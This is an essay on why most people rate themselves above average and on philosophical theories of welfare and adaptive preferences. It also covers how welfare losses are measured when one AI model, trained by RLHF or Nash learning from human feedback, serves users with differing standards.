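Santos-Pinto and Sobel derive several further results, some of which researchers can check. The more people's weights vary, the further ahead of the population the average person believes they are. Having more skills to choose from has a similar effect. Suppose everyone thinks exactly two skills matter, and matter equally. If there are only three skills to choose from, a third of people will pick the same two as Petra. If there are ten, only one person in 45 will, and 62% will pick neither of hers. By Petra's standard, those people have no ability, however long they have practised the skills they chose. A real driver would surely give some credit for skills outside her favourite two, so adding more skills probably has a weaker effect than in this version of the model.

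Easy tasks should also make people think better of themselves. Santos-Pinto and Sobel treat a task as easy when everyone has plenty of opportunity to improve at it. Suppose every driver in the example received five extra days, so that practice time ranged from 5 to 15 days. The median driver would then rank herself above 75% of the population instead of 64%, because her 56% advantage would put her ahead of all the drivers who use the other weights.

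This fits half of what Justin Kruger found in 1999 when he asked students to rate themselves on eight abilities. They rated themselves above average at using a computer mouse, driving, cycling and saving money, but below average at telling jokes, chess, juggling and programming. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy also describe people mistakenly believing that they are worse than others on hard tasks. Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model can explain why most people feel above average, and why the feeling is weaker for hard skills, but they admit that they have no realistic account of how people's own choices would make most of them feel below average at a skill like juggling.

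### Do people really use their own definitions?

In the model, people define ability for themselves and then apply that definition to everyone. Santos-Pinto and Sobel describe a 1989 test by David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg. Some participants could draw on a list of six attributes to define a trait, and others had only four or two. The shorter the list, the less people rated themselves above others. Their self-ratings also fell when they had to use criteria someone else had chosen.

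*Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (McElwee and Dunning, 1995) reports five studies in which people who rated themselves differently on a trait also tended to have different behaviour in mind. Two people may therefore agree about how they behave but disagree about whether they are "dominant", because they mean different things by the word.

The most detailed evidence on drivers comes from four experiments with 638 students at the University of California, San Diego. In *I am a better driver than you think*, Roy and Liersch (2013) asked students to rate their driving from 0 to 100, where 50 meant better than half of other people, and then to say how others would rate them. In the first experiment, 88 students rated themselves at 70 on average but thought others would rate them at 65.

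The same students ranked seven driving skills, such as alertness, braking and signalling, by importance. On average, they rated themselves 81 on the skill they considered most important and 63 on the least important. When Roy and Liersch reordered the skills by how important the students thought they were to other people, the gap nearly vanished, with average ratings of 76 for the top skill and 72 for the bottom one. Students seemed to know that they were better drivers by their own definition than by other people's.

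A third experiment divided 304 students into three groups. The first group rated themselves as before. The second did so after reading a ten-point description of good driving by the National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation. The third read the same description and had to base their ratings on it, so they could not choose their own definition.

| Group | Own rating | Rating expected from others | Gap |
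|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 72.4 | 67.0 | 5.4 |
| Read the definition | 71.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| Had to use the definition | 69.3 | 68.0 | 1.3 |

Just reading an expert definition changed little, so lacking a better definition was not why the students had used their own. Requiring them to use the expert definition closed most of the gap. The left-hand column gives the model little support, though. If students rated themselves highly mainly because each had picked a convenient definition, imposing a common one should have pulled the average down towards 50. It fell by only three points, which could have been chance. Self-chosen definitions explain why people rate themselves at 70 much less well than they explain why people expect others to disagree with them.

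This conclusion is tentative. The students could still decide which of the ten points mattered most, and they may have been better than the drivers they were imagining. Roy and Liersch did not measure how well anyone drove. Still, most of the high rating appears to have some other cause.

In the last experiment, 44 of 80 students expected others to rate them lower than they rated themselves. Only 20 of those 44 thought that only their own rating was right. The other 24 thought that both ratings were valid or that the lower one was. People can evidently keep their own standard while accepting that someone else's is reasonable, which helps if a society is to contain many standards.

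### Skills that most people have

Most people can be above average without disagreeing about anything if a few people are very bad. Suppose nine drivers score 8 out of 10 and a tenth scores 2. The mean is 7.4, so nine of them are above it. Statisticians call this distribution negatively skewed. Real driving might look like this, since most people manage well and a few are dangerous.

Roy, Liersch and Broomell (2013), in *People believe that they are prototypically good or bad*, asked 55 students to rate themselves on ten skills and say how each skill was distributed. The students gave themselves 76 out of 100 for tying shoes and about 24 for magic tricks and martial arts. They rated themselves highest on skills they thought most people had and a few lacked, and lowest on skills they thought few people had. The correlation between average self-rating and this perceived skew was 0.84 in absolute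 value. In a second study, 53 students in the United States and South Africa estimated what share of people were very good, good, average, bad or very bad at each skill. On seven of the ten skills, their self-ratings were close to the level they thought most common. People who say they are good at cycling may only mean that they cycle about as well as most people.

That would explain high ratings without private standards or vanity, but it fits poorly with the question the students answered, which was what share of people they were better than. A skewed distribution can put most people above the mean, but no distribution can put most people above the median. In the example of ten drivers, the nine good ones are equally good, so none of them is better than half of the others.

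Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, argues that people confuse being good at something with being better than others at it, especially on subjective scales. Data from Roy and colleagues support him. In their second study, besides the percentile question, they asked students how good they were, from very bad to very good. The answers to the two questions were closely correlated, at about 0.95 on average. If a student reports 90 for tying her shoes because she ties them well, she has misread a question about rank rather than overrated herself.

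A skewed spread of ability is a less convincing explanation of high self-ratings for driving than for tying shoelaces. Only 22% of the students in the first study thought that most people drove well and a few very badly, while 64% described a symmetrical spread. They still gave themselves an average of 63. Roy and colleagues also found that students rated themselves above both the mean and the most common level in their own estimates for one skill, detecting other people's emotions. Private definitions should matter most for abilities like this one, which are vague and hard to observe.

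### Honest differences and self-flattery

Santos-Pinto and Sobel point out that their proof also works in reverse. People who can't change their skills but can choose their weights will choose weights that favour the skills they already have, and most will again rate themselves above average. So a survey in which most people rate themselves above average can't show whether Petra practised parking because she valued it or values parking because she is good at it.

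They suggest some ways to tell whether people choose a standard to suit themselves or build up the skills they already value. Basketball players can practise free throws but can't become taller. If tall players give height more weight than short players do, they are choosing their standard to suit themselves, because nobody has invested in being tall. A study of Swedish drivers that Santos-Pinto and Sobel cite found that people with a month's experience rated themselves below average, people with a year's experience above it, and people with three years' experience higher still. This would happen if drivers gradually built up the skills they value. It may also happen because most drivers never have a serious accident, and each year without one gives them a reason to feel competent.

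Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, came close to running the basketball test. They gave 24 Cornell University students a word puzzle that was supposedly soon to appear in entrance exams for graduate, law and medical schools. About half got an easy version and were told they were in the top 15%. The rest got a hard version and were told they were in the bottom 30%. Then, supposedly as a favour to another researcher, the students filled in a questionnaire about why a person's marriage had lasted 25 years. They rated the importance of facts about the person, such as being the youngest child, having a mother who worked, or being religious, and reported which of these were true of themselves.

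Students who had just failed a puzzle unrelated to marriage thought that the features they shared with the happily married person were more important than those they didn't share, by 0.67 standard deviations. For students who had just succeeded, the difference was 0.11. Nobody can practise being the youngest child, so the students who failed had not come to share such features by working at what they valued. They seem to have changed their theory of a good marriage to repair their self-esteem.

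Two companion experiments had similar results. Among 32 students, those who were about to play a therapist in front of others rated their own characteristics as more important to a therapist's success, while those who were only going to watch did not. In the last experiment, 20 students described their personalities and, one to two weeks later, failed the puzzle. They then rated strangers with traits like their own more favorably than strangers without them. Because they had already described themselves, they must have changed their idea of what makes a person impressive rather than their account of themselves.

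The samples are very small, and in each experiment the key comparison only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the size of the effect could easily be wrong. However, later work partly supports these findings. In *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, Logg, Haran and Moore (2018) found that wanting to look good did raise people's belief that they were better than average, but that a clearer standard or a more precise definition of the trait reduced or removed this effect.

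People can also overrate themselves without changing the standard. Tournament chess players have public ratings that go up and down with their results, so they can't choose a definition of skill that suits them. For *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 of these players, who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. The players thought their true ability was 89 points higher than their rating. Under the usual rating formula, a player with an 89-point lead should score about five points out of every eight, and these players expected a similar result against opponents with the same rating as their own. Some may have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but within a year only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed.

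According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, the researchers designed the study partly to answer critics who thought people were merely choosing flattering criteria. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes a similar finding by Santos-Pinto and Young Joon Park in 2010, that chess and poker players predicted better tournament scores than they achieved. So Santos-Pinto, who helped develop the most generous explanation for high self-ratings, also has evidence that it doesn't cover every case.

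We can ask two questions about anyone who claims to be doing well by their own standard. Would a stranger who applied that standard to the same facts agree? And did the person hold the standard before they knew how they would score on it? Petra passes both tests. The chess players fail the first, because the rating lists show what their results were worth. The students who failed the puzzle might pass the first, since they were youngest children, but they seem to have settled on their standard after failing. Changing one's standard late isn't always self-deception, because people discover what they care about by trying things. The two tests don't show whether a late change makes people better off, or whether a high opinion of oneself is good for a person at all.

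Dunning and colleagues concede that most people can truly be above average if each uses a different definition. But they worry that people also apply their private definitions to others. Nils loses nothing if Petra merely thinks he parks badly, but if she becomes a driving examiner, she may fail people who can handle an icy road because they can't park in a tight space.

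## Does meeting a standard you chose make you better off?

Suppose Karl wanted to spend five evenings a week with his children, moved to a four-day week, and now manages all five. Some philosophers think he is better off because he has met his own standard. Others think he is better off because the evenings are pleasant, or because being close to one's children is good for anyone. In most lives it makes no difference which view is right, but it matters when someone sets a standard that is very low or strange, or that they would have rejected if they had known more. People who are free to choose their own standards will sometimes choose each of these kinds.

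### Getting what you want

On the desire theory of welfare, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists took it up in the twentieth century because they could observe what people chose but not how they felt. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) presents what may be the best argument for it, that it's hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The theory can explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them. If someone truly had no interest in friendship, it wouldn't be obvious that having friends would do her any good.

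The theory also explains why feeling successful isn't enough. On its standard version, whether a desire is fulfilled depends only on whether the desired thing happens, not on what the person feels. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone who wanted to write a great novel would not get what she wanted from the machine, because she would only believe that she had written one. The chess players who overestimated their own ability likewise felt successful when they were not.

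Not every desire looks like a standard of success, though. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose, which is always at hand. If we add up fulfilled desires, taking the drug improves your life, but few people would agree to it. Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or large parts of it. Heathwood objects that some people never form such desires, and that their lives can still go well or badly. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses an approach on which it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships that they strongly and stably identify with. This approach comes close to what Karl means by doing well, and it would exclude a craving for a drug.

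Some standards aren't about the person's own welfare. Parfit also imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping very much that she would recover, and never learning that she did. Her recovery fulfils his desire, but it doesn't seem to improve his life. Barrett (2025) argues that something is good for a person when they desire it for their own sake, which would exclude the stranger's recovery. It could also exclude much of what a devoted charity worker counts as success. She might meet her standard in full but ruin her health doing so, and she would be right to say that she succeeded and that succeeding harmed her.

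### Reaching your goals and living well

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of success in *What Is Equality?* (1981). Relative success is how far someone has met the goals they set themselves. Overall success is how valuable their life is as a whole, which people judge by their convictions about what makes any life worth living. Dworkin gives the example of people who would be brilliant lawyers but only good artists. One chooses law because he expects to do it so well. Another chooses art because she thinks it matters far more than anything lawyers do, and accepts that she will fall further short of her goals.

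Dworkin also describes a person of limited talents who chooses a limited life because succeeding at something is so important to him, and another who picks nearly impossible goals because the challenge gives her life meaning. Ten years later, the first may have met every goal and the second none. She could still think she has had the better life, and he could agree if he came to think his goals had been too small.

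Success "by one's own lights" can therefore mean relative success or overall success. An assistant that asked Karl each month whether he had met his goals would track relative success. To learn about overall success, it would have to ask whether he still thought those goals were worth a large part of his life, a harder question that people answer less often.

Overall success is also very hard to compare between people. Dworkin imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, similar health, moderately successful careers and about the same daily enjoyment. Jack thinks any ordinary life full of projects is valuable. Jill thinks a life that achieves little and leaves nothing behind is a failure. Jack will rate his life highly and Jill will rate hers low, although their lives are almost the same apart from these beliefs.

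We could try to correct for this by asking each of them to compare their life with the best and worst they can imagine. Suppose Jack puts his life 50 points above the worst and 50 below the best, while Jill puts hers 10 points from each. Jack is doing better than Jill if we measure up from the worst life, but worse if we measure down from the best. Dworkin was arguing against the idea that governments should make people equal in welfare, and he saw no reason to move money from Jack to Jill merely because she is harder to please. The example is just as much a problem for anyone who wants to add up how well people are doing by their own standards. If everybody adopted Jack's philosophy, the total would rise sharply, but it isn't clear that anyone's life would have improved.

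### Lowering the bar

Now suppose Karl took the senior post after all. He still wants five evenings a week with his children but gets two, so he is 40% of the way to his goal. After a year he decides that two evenings are plenty, which puts him at 100%, even though he sees his children no more often than before.

A desire theorist can say more about this than a percentage shows. Frustrated desires make a life worse, so suppose that having five evenings would be worth 10 points to Karl and that wanting them in vain lowers his welfare by 10. When he gives up the desire, he goes from −10 to 0. If he also has a milder wish for two evenings, worth 4 points, and gets them, he ends up at 4. Giving up the first desire has helped him, but he is still 6 points worse off than he would have been with five evenings. That seems about right for many real cases. Someone who loses a leg, for example, has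 surely done herself some good if she stops wanting to run marathons.

If Karl learns to want his two evenings as intensely as he once wanted five, he scores 10 and ranks level with a father who has all five, which is a problem for the theory. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, writes that few commentators want to dismiss such scaled-back desires altogether, despite the criticism they have attracted. But it is hard to say which of these desires count.

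The best-known treatment is Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and tells himself that they are sour. Elster points out that for a utilitarian who counts satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference can't justify the arrangement that produced it. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. He doesn't object to people knowingly adjusting their wants to what is possible, which he distinguishes as character planning.

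The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a similar worry about people who have been poor or oppressed for most of their lives. Sen discusses a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. Sen's explanation is that the widows had learned to expect very little. They may instead have been less willing to complain to an official, in which case they had the same standard as the men but answered differently.

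In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for much of her life. Only the men there moved on to better-paid work. Jayamma accepted this as how things were and didn't protest. An assistant that took her standard as given might help her carry bricks with less back pain, but it would have no reason to bring up the better-paid work.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster defines adaptive preferences only by how they form. A preference is adaptive if it arose unconsciously to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, whether or not that thing was worth having. Sen and Nussbaum go beyond process and want to judge lives partly by what people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or getting an education. Nussbaum lists ten such capabilities. This approach protects Jayamma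 from her own low expectations, but it does so by giving other people a say in how well she is doing.

### Would you still want it if you knew more?

Many defenders of desire theory have tried to avoid this by counting only the desires people would have if they were well informed. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for cherry pie but doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. If he knew, he probably wouldn't want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a harder case, about an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay, but he has no idea what the other two lives would be like.

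The monk is still the judge if the abbot lets him spend a summer in the garden and then asks him again. But if the abbot decides for him that a better-informed monk would prefer gardening, the judgement is the abbot's, even if he means well. An AI that predicted what its users would want if they knew more would likewise be judging for them. Its predictions might be right more often than the users are, but it would no longer be trying to make them better off by their own judgement.

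Even a correct prediction of what someone would want if fully informed can be a poor guide to what is good for him now. James Griffin remarked that if he fully understood every possible pleasure, he would want many new things, perhaps including caviar, but that serving him caviar now, before he has acquired the taste, would do him no favour. Some philosophers therefore ask what the informed version of a person would want for the uninformed one. Heathwood objects that the informed self might despise the uninformed one and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the uninformed one, but then we would be explaining a person's good in terms of itself.

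More information may also leave what a person wants unchanged. John Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. In the encyclopedia's version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options, so more facts might not put her off. Jayamma presumably knew that the men were paid more, so telling her might not have changed anything either.

Another approach is to ask whether people endorse their desires on reflection. That helps with Parfit's drug, since most addicts would rather not have the craving. It works badly in Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who wants not to wash the dishes but also wants to be rid of that wish. If her considered view always takes priority, the desire that came from her upbringing overrides the other one.

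Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, offers a better test. He asks whether the true explanation of a preference could still hold once the person knew it. If a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, people in the audience may want ice cream and think it's because ice cream is nice. The real explanation works only while they are unaware of it. Colburn calls this covert influence and argues that it undermines autonomy, by which he means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are too high.

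Suppose Karl says, "I can't get home five nights a week in this job, so I'm going to make the most of two." He knows why his standard changed and he stands by it, so this is character planning. If he instead says that children do better when their father isn't around much, but would drop this theory as soon as he noticed how convenient it was, that is sour grapes. Colburn's test leaves Karl to decide how many evenings a father should spend at home.

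This test has two weaknesses as a measure of welfare. First, Karl can't apply it to himself while the influence is working, so someone else has to suspect him of self-deception and could be wrong. Second, it was designed to protect autonomy, so someone can pass it and still be badly off. A prisoner passes if he knowingly gives up hope of release and learns to value his exercise hour. Jayamma might pass too, if she had thought clearly about her chances and decided that hoping for more would only make her miserable.

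Dworkin's distinction catches some cases that Colburn's test misses. Lowering a goal raises relative success at once, but it doesn't raise overall success unless the person's deeper convictions change too. If Karl still believes that a good father knows his children well, he can hit his new target every week and be dissatisfied with his life. The prisoner would probably say that his life was going badly and that he was coping with it. So people's own judgement can often reveal a lowered standard, if someone asks them about more than their goals. Their judgement can't reveal it when their convictions have also adapted, as Sen feared the widows' had.

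### Aims worth having whoever holds them

On objective theories, some things, usually including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. One version, perfectionism, holds that such things are good because they develop human nature. The most persuasive argument for objective theories starts from the experience of choosing. A novelist wants to write a great novel because she thinks it would be worth doing, and she would be puzzled to hear that it is worth doing because she wants to. According to the encyclopedia, following Aristotle, we desire things because we think they are good, and the desire theory has this backwards. If that is correct, people who choose a standard of success are trying to find out what is good for them, and they can get it wrong.

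The usual complaint is that this view is elitist, since it implies that the happy grass-counter is wasting her life. One reply is that a theory can be elitist and true. Another is that a view about what is good for people doesn't justify interfering with them, and that living by one's own informed choices may be one of the goods on the list. A third reply combines the two approaches in a hybrid theory, on which friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they also want or enjoy it. The grass-counter would then gain little from counting, but she would also gain nothing from being forced to return to mathematics.

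A hybrid theory seems to fit the cases best. It explains what is wrong with the fox's contentment without implying that we could improve a person's life with things she will never care about. Someone still has to decide which things are worthwhile, and people who disagree about that will disagree about who is doing well. They can still agree that Ruth, who works to pay for her parents' care, and Karl, who wants time with his children, are both aiming at something worthwhile. Objective theories can accept many different standards while ruling some out, and they would probably allow most of what people ordinarily want from life.

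### Above average and still dissatisfied

We can't learn from any of these theories how people feel when they succeed. Psychologists study this as subjective well-being, which usually means how satisfied people are with their lives and how often they have pleasant and unpleasant emotions. For a desire theorist, people's ratings of their own satisfaction and emotions are at best evidence of welfare, because people can be pleased by a false belief or unaware that they got what they wanted.

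Even if most people can truthfully rank themselves above average, as in the example of Petra and the other drivers, they often aren't pleased with themselves. *The second pugilist's plight* (Davidai and Deri, 2019) explains why. In 12 studies (four of them preregistered) with 2,474 participants, people thought they were better than average but compared themselves with others who were well above it. A driver who correctly puts herself in the 64th percentile may still feel mediocre if she compares herself with a driver in the 90th.

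Davidai and Deri trace this to memory, since outstanding people come to mind more easily than ordinary ones. People don't seem to do it to flatter themselves indirectly, because participants still compared themselves with above-average people when they felt inadequate, had just seen objective evidence that they had performed poorly, or were judging themselves on something they had long been bad at. They even did it for rudeness, where nobody wants to be above average. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people feel "a unidirectional drive upward" when they compare abilities. According to Noba's *Social Comparison*, people also prefer to compare themselves with others like them, so a professional athlete looks to other professionals rather than amateurs.

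This is a serious problem for the hope that people will be content once they can choose what to be good at. Even if Petra chooses parking as her standard, she doesn't seem to choose whom she compares herself with. If she joins a group of parking enthusiasts, she will remember the best of them more easily than the rest. Davidai and Deri studied which comparisons people make, though, and a painful comparison may also show someone how to improve.

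People sometimes protect themselves by deciding that whatever they are bad at doesn't matter. The Cornell students did something like this when they revised their theories of marriage after failing a puzzle. The experiments were randomised, so failure probably caused the change, but they did not establish whether the change made the students happier. People keep comparing themselves with strong performers even at things they have always done badly, so dismissing a skill may bring less relief than one would hope.

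### Respect from people you know

Other people's opinions also affect how satisfied someone is. In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011), later published in *Psychological Science*, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues compared the effects of money with those of respect and admiration in face-to-face groups such as friends and coworkers.

In the first of their four studies, 80 students from 12 groups, such as sororities and officer-training units, rated how much they respected one another. The researchers measured each student's standing by combining these ratings with the student's own view of their standing and the number of leadership posts they had held. A student whose standing was one standard deviation higher reported well-being about 0.35 standard deviations higher. For family income relative to the rest of the group, the figure was only 0.02.

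A survey of 315 American adults found the same pattern. The link between respect and well-being shrank by about a third after the researchers accounted for extraversion, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and nearly vanished when they also controlled for how accepted people felt. Respect may therefore matter mostly because respected people feel that they belong. But the survey measured everything at once, so it is also possible that being cheerful makes people feel more accepted and respected.

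The third study was a randomised experiment with 228 people. Some compared themselves with people who had no respect or influence in any of their groups, and others with people who had a great deal. Those who compared themselves with the people lacking respect and influence then reported well-being a little over half a standard deviation higher. Comparisons with people who ranked very high or very low in money, education and job status made no difference. The experiment shows that a few minutes of comparison can change how people feel just afterwards, but it didn't test whether changing their real standing would do the same.

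The last study followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it. Their life satisfaction tended to rise if they felt more respected in their new workplace than they had among their classmates, and to fall if they felt less respected. Changes in respect predicted changes in well-being better than changes in income did. Following the same people over time rules out explanations based on fixed personality, but it doesn't show which change came first. Graduates who are happy for another reason, such as enjoying a new city, may well feel more respected by their colleagues as a result.

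Respect depends on other people, so a person can't get it just by choosing a standard. Suppose Karl leaves work early every day and all his friends are ambitious accountants. He may do very well by his own standard and still lose their respect. These results suggest that losing it would make him less content, and that he would do better with a few friends who also valued evenings at home.

What people value seems to matter too. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research by Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan in which people who attached great importance to wealth and possessions tended to report lower well-being. Money may be a bad standard to live by, or people who are already anxious or unhappy may put more faith in it. Either is possible because the research did not assign people's values at random.

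### When somebody else sets the standard, and when nobody does

Schools provide something close to a natural experiment on rank, because two pupils with the same test score can be near the top of one class and in the middle of another. Using records of pupils across England, Richard Murphy and Felix Weinhardt found in *Top of the Class* (2020) that pupils who had ranked higher in primary school did better in secondary school than equally able pupils who had ranked lower, even though their new teachers and classmates didn't know their old rank. The higher-ranked pupils were also more confident. Herbert Marsh and others have found a similar pattern in many countries, with equally able pupils thinking less of their own academic ability if their schoolmates are stronger.

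Because a pupil's rank depends partly on who happens to be in the class, these differences are better evidence of a cause than a simple correlation would be. But they concern marks and confidence, not life satisfaction, and the school had chosen the standard. Murphy and Weinhardt did find that primary-school rank affected which subjects pupils later chose. A child who was best at arithmetic in a weak class may come to think of herself as a maths person. In a sense she has then chosen her own standard, but she chose it because of who was in her class when she was ten.

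A few experiments have let adults set their own targets for investment returns or for solving puzzles. People who set ambitious targets and met them were more satisfied than people who set modest targets and met them. This is evidence against lowering your standards as a way to become happier, since both groups met the targets they chose. But the ambitious group also achieved more, and the two groups may have been different kinds of people to begin with.

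The University of Basel's *Live better with attainable goals* (2019), which describes a study of more than 970 people, reports that those who saw their goals as attainable had higher well-being later on. But an attainable goal need not be a modest one, and people with money and good health have reason to think that more of their goals are within reach. To find out whether choosing a standard helps in itself, researchers would have to let some people set their own, give others an equally difficult one, and ask both groups a year or more later how their lives were going, which none of these studies did.

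## What does average welfare lose when one AI model serves everyone?

To say how much welfare people lose when a single model serves everyone, we have to add up how well they do by different standards. But we can't work out from Ruth's and Karl's preferences how many of her points equal one of his.

### Adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities anyway. It starts from gambles, which show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Suppose Karl values the senior post at 3.4 points, the four-day week at 7.4, and a third job with low pay and long hours at 1. He should be indifferent between the senior post for certain and a gamble with a 37.5% chance of the four-day week and a 62.5% chance of the bad job, because 3.4 is 37.5% of the way from 1 to 7.4.

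Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities if the planner chooses consistently between gambles and is indifferent whenever everyone affected is indifferent. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this theorem to justify judging an AI by such a sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Karl's gambles fix the proportions of his scale but not the size of its units, so the planner still has to decide how much each of his points counts. A common solution is to give each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The table applies this to the two original jobs, then again with the bad job added, which is worth 1 point to Ruth as well.

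| Advice | Sum of original points | Sum on 0–1 scales, two jobs | Sum on 0–1 scales, three jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior post for both | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Four-day week for both | 13.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Senior post for Ruth, four-day week for Karl | 15.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With two jobs, the first two rows tie because the scaling erases the difference between Karl's 4 points at stake and Ruth's 2. Adding a job that neither would take breaks the tie. The gap between the worst and best options depends on which options are on the list, and a 0–1 scale assumes that this gap matters equally to everyone. The assumption is reasonable when people face similar stakes, but wrong if the worst option would slightly annoy Ruth and end Karl's relationship with his children. Someone could still defend the scaling as fair because it gives everyone an equal say, like one vote each, but that doesn't make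 it a good measure of welfare.

If we score people by how much of their own standard they have met, easy standards inflate the total. Karl went from 40% to 100% just by lowering his goal from five evenings a week to the two he was getting. If Ruth has reached 80% of her income goal, the sum of their scores rises from 1.2 to 1.8, although neither of their lives has changed. A developer who trained an assistant to maximise this total would reward it for talking people into modest goals. The assistant would also favour people who already had modest goals. Suppose an hour of help would get Mia all the way to her goal of cooking one new dish, but would get Tom only a thousandth of the way to becoming a concert pianist. The total rises more if the hour goes to Mia, however much Tom cares about the piano.

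We can avoid the first of these problems by applying the same standard before and after a change. Karl scores 40% both times by his old standard and 100% both times by his new one, so his apparent gain comes entirely from switching standards.

We can draw some conclusions without comparing one person's utility with another's. If everybody gets the outcome they rank highest, any sum of their utilities with positive weights is as large as it can be. That is why the last row of the table is best in every column, though the size of its lead varies. We can also count how many people gain and how many lose. But a single model often has to choose between a reply that suits some users and one that suits others, and we can't say which is better on average without comparing their utilities.

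### Learning from unreliable choices

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether training on people's choices produces a model that serves them well on average. In their theory, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible reply to a request. A user's utilities don't have to reach 0 or 1, so someone might value every reply between 0.4 and 0.5. Adding different users' utilities assumes that 0.5 means the same for everyone.

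When a user compares replies x and y, the chance of picking x is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y)))

where u is that user's own utility. The parameter β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer, and has nothing to do with the β that earlier set the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At β = 0, every choice is a coin toss. At β = 5, a user who prefers x by 0.1 picks it 62% of the time, and one who prefers it by 0.5 picks it 92% of the time. At β = 50, even the lead of 0.1 is enough for 99%. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a realistic user might pick the worst reply over the best one time in a hundred, which makes β about 4.6.

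RLHF pools these choices and fits one reward model to them, as if a single person had made them all. Gölz and colleagues call this person a "mythical user". This closely resembles the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. A reply's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the fitted rewards rank replies in the same order as their Borda scores. If there is no limit on how far training can change the model, it ends up always giving the reply with the highest Borda score.

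Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in average welfare by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. The best achievable average comes from the single policy that someone who knew all the users' utilities would choose for everyone. A distortion of 2 means that the method could deliver only half of that average. For large β and unlimited data, the results are roughly as follows.

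| Method | Model can give any reply | Model must stay close to its starting version |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β, and sometimes unlimited |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best guarantee possible from one comparison per user | β/2 | β/2 |

Nash learning does not use scores. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a mix of replies, and the player whose reply users prefer wins. The algorithm searches for a mix that no other mix would beat more than half the time. In the worst case, the best achievable average welfare is (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) times the average under Nash learning. This ratio is about 2.34 at β = 4.6, so Nash learning delivers at least about 43% of the best achievable average, and usually more.

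The proof starts with a single user whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The chance that this user picks x over y, minus one half, is at most β(u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)), where ℓ shrinks as β grows and is about 0.099 at β = 5. Averaging over users gives the same inequality for average utilities. Let x come from the Nash mix and y from the best possible mix. Users pick the Nash mix over any rival at least half the time on average, so the bound can't be negative. At β = 5, the best average utility is therefore at most 0.25/0.099, or about 2.5, times the Nash average.

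Gölz and colleagues point out that the theory also applies to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, and the site fits one set of scores to everybody's votes, as RLHF does. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it.

### How comparisons hide strong preferences

No method can guarantee better than about β/2 from one comparison per user, because choices reveal too little about intensity. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible replies. About 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The other 80% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The special reply is worth 0.20 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08. But when users compare the special reply with any other, it wins exactly half the time, because the users who strongly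 prefer it are outnumbered by those who slightly prefer the alternative. The other replies also tie with one another, so even with infinitely many comparisons nobody could tell which reply was special.

The enthusiasts' preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%, because nobody can pick a reply more than 100% of the time. The problem gets worse as people pick the reply they prefer more reliably. At β = 50, people with a mild preference and people with a passionate one both pick their preferred reply almost every time. Choices show how much people care only if people sometimes pick the reply they like less.

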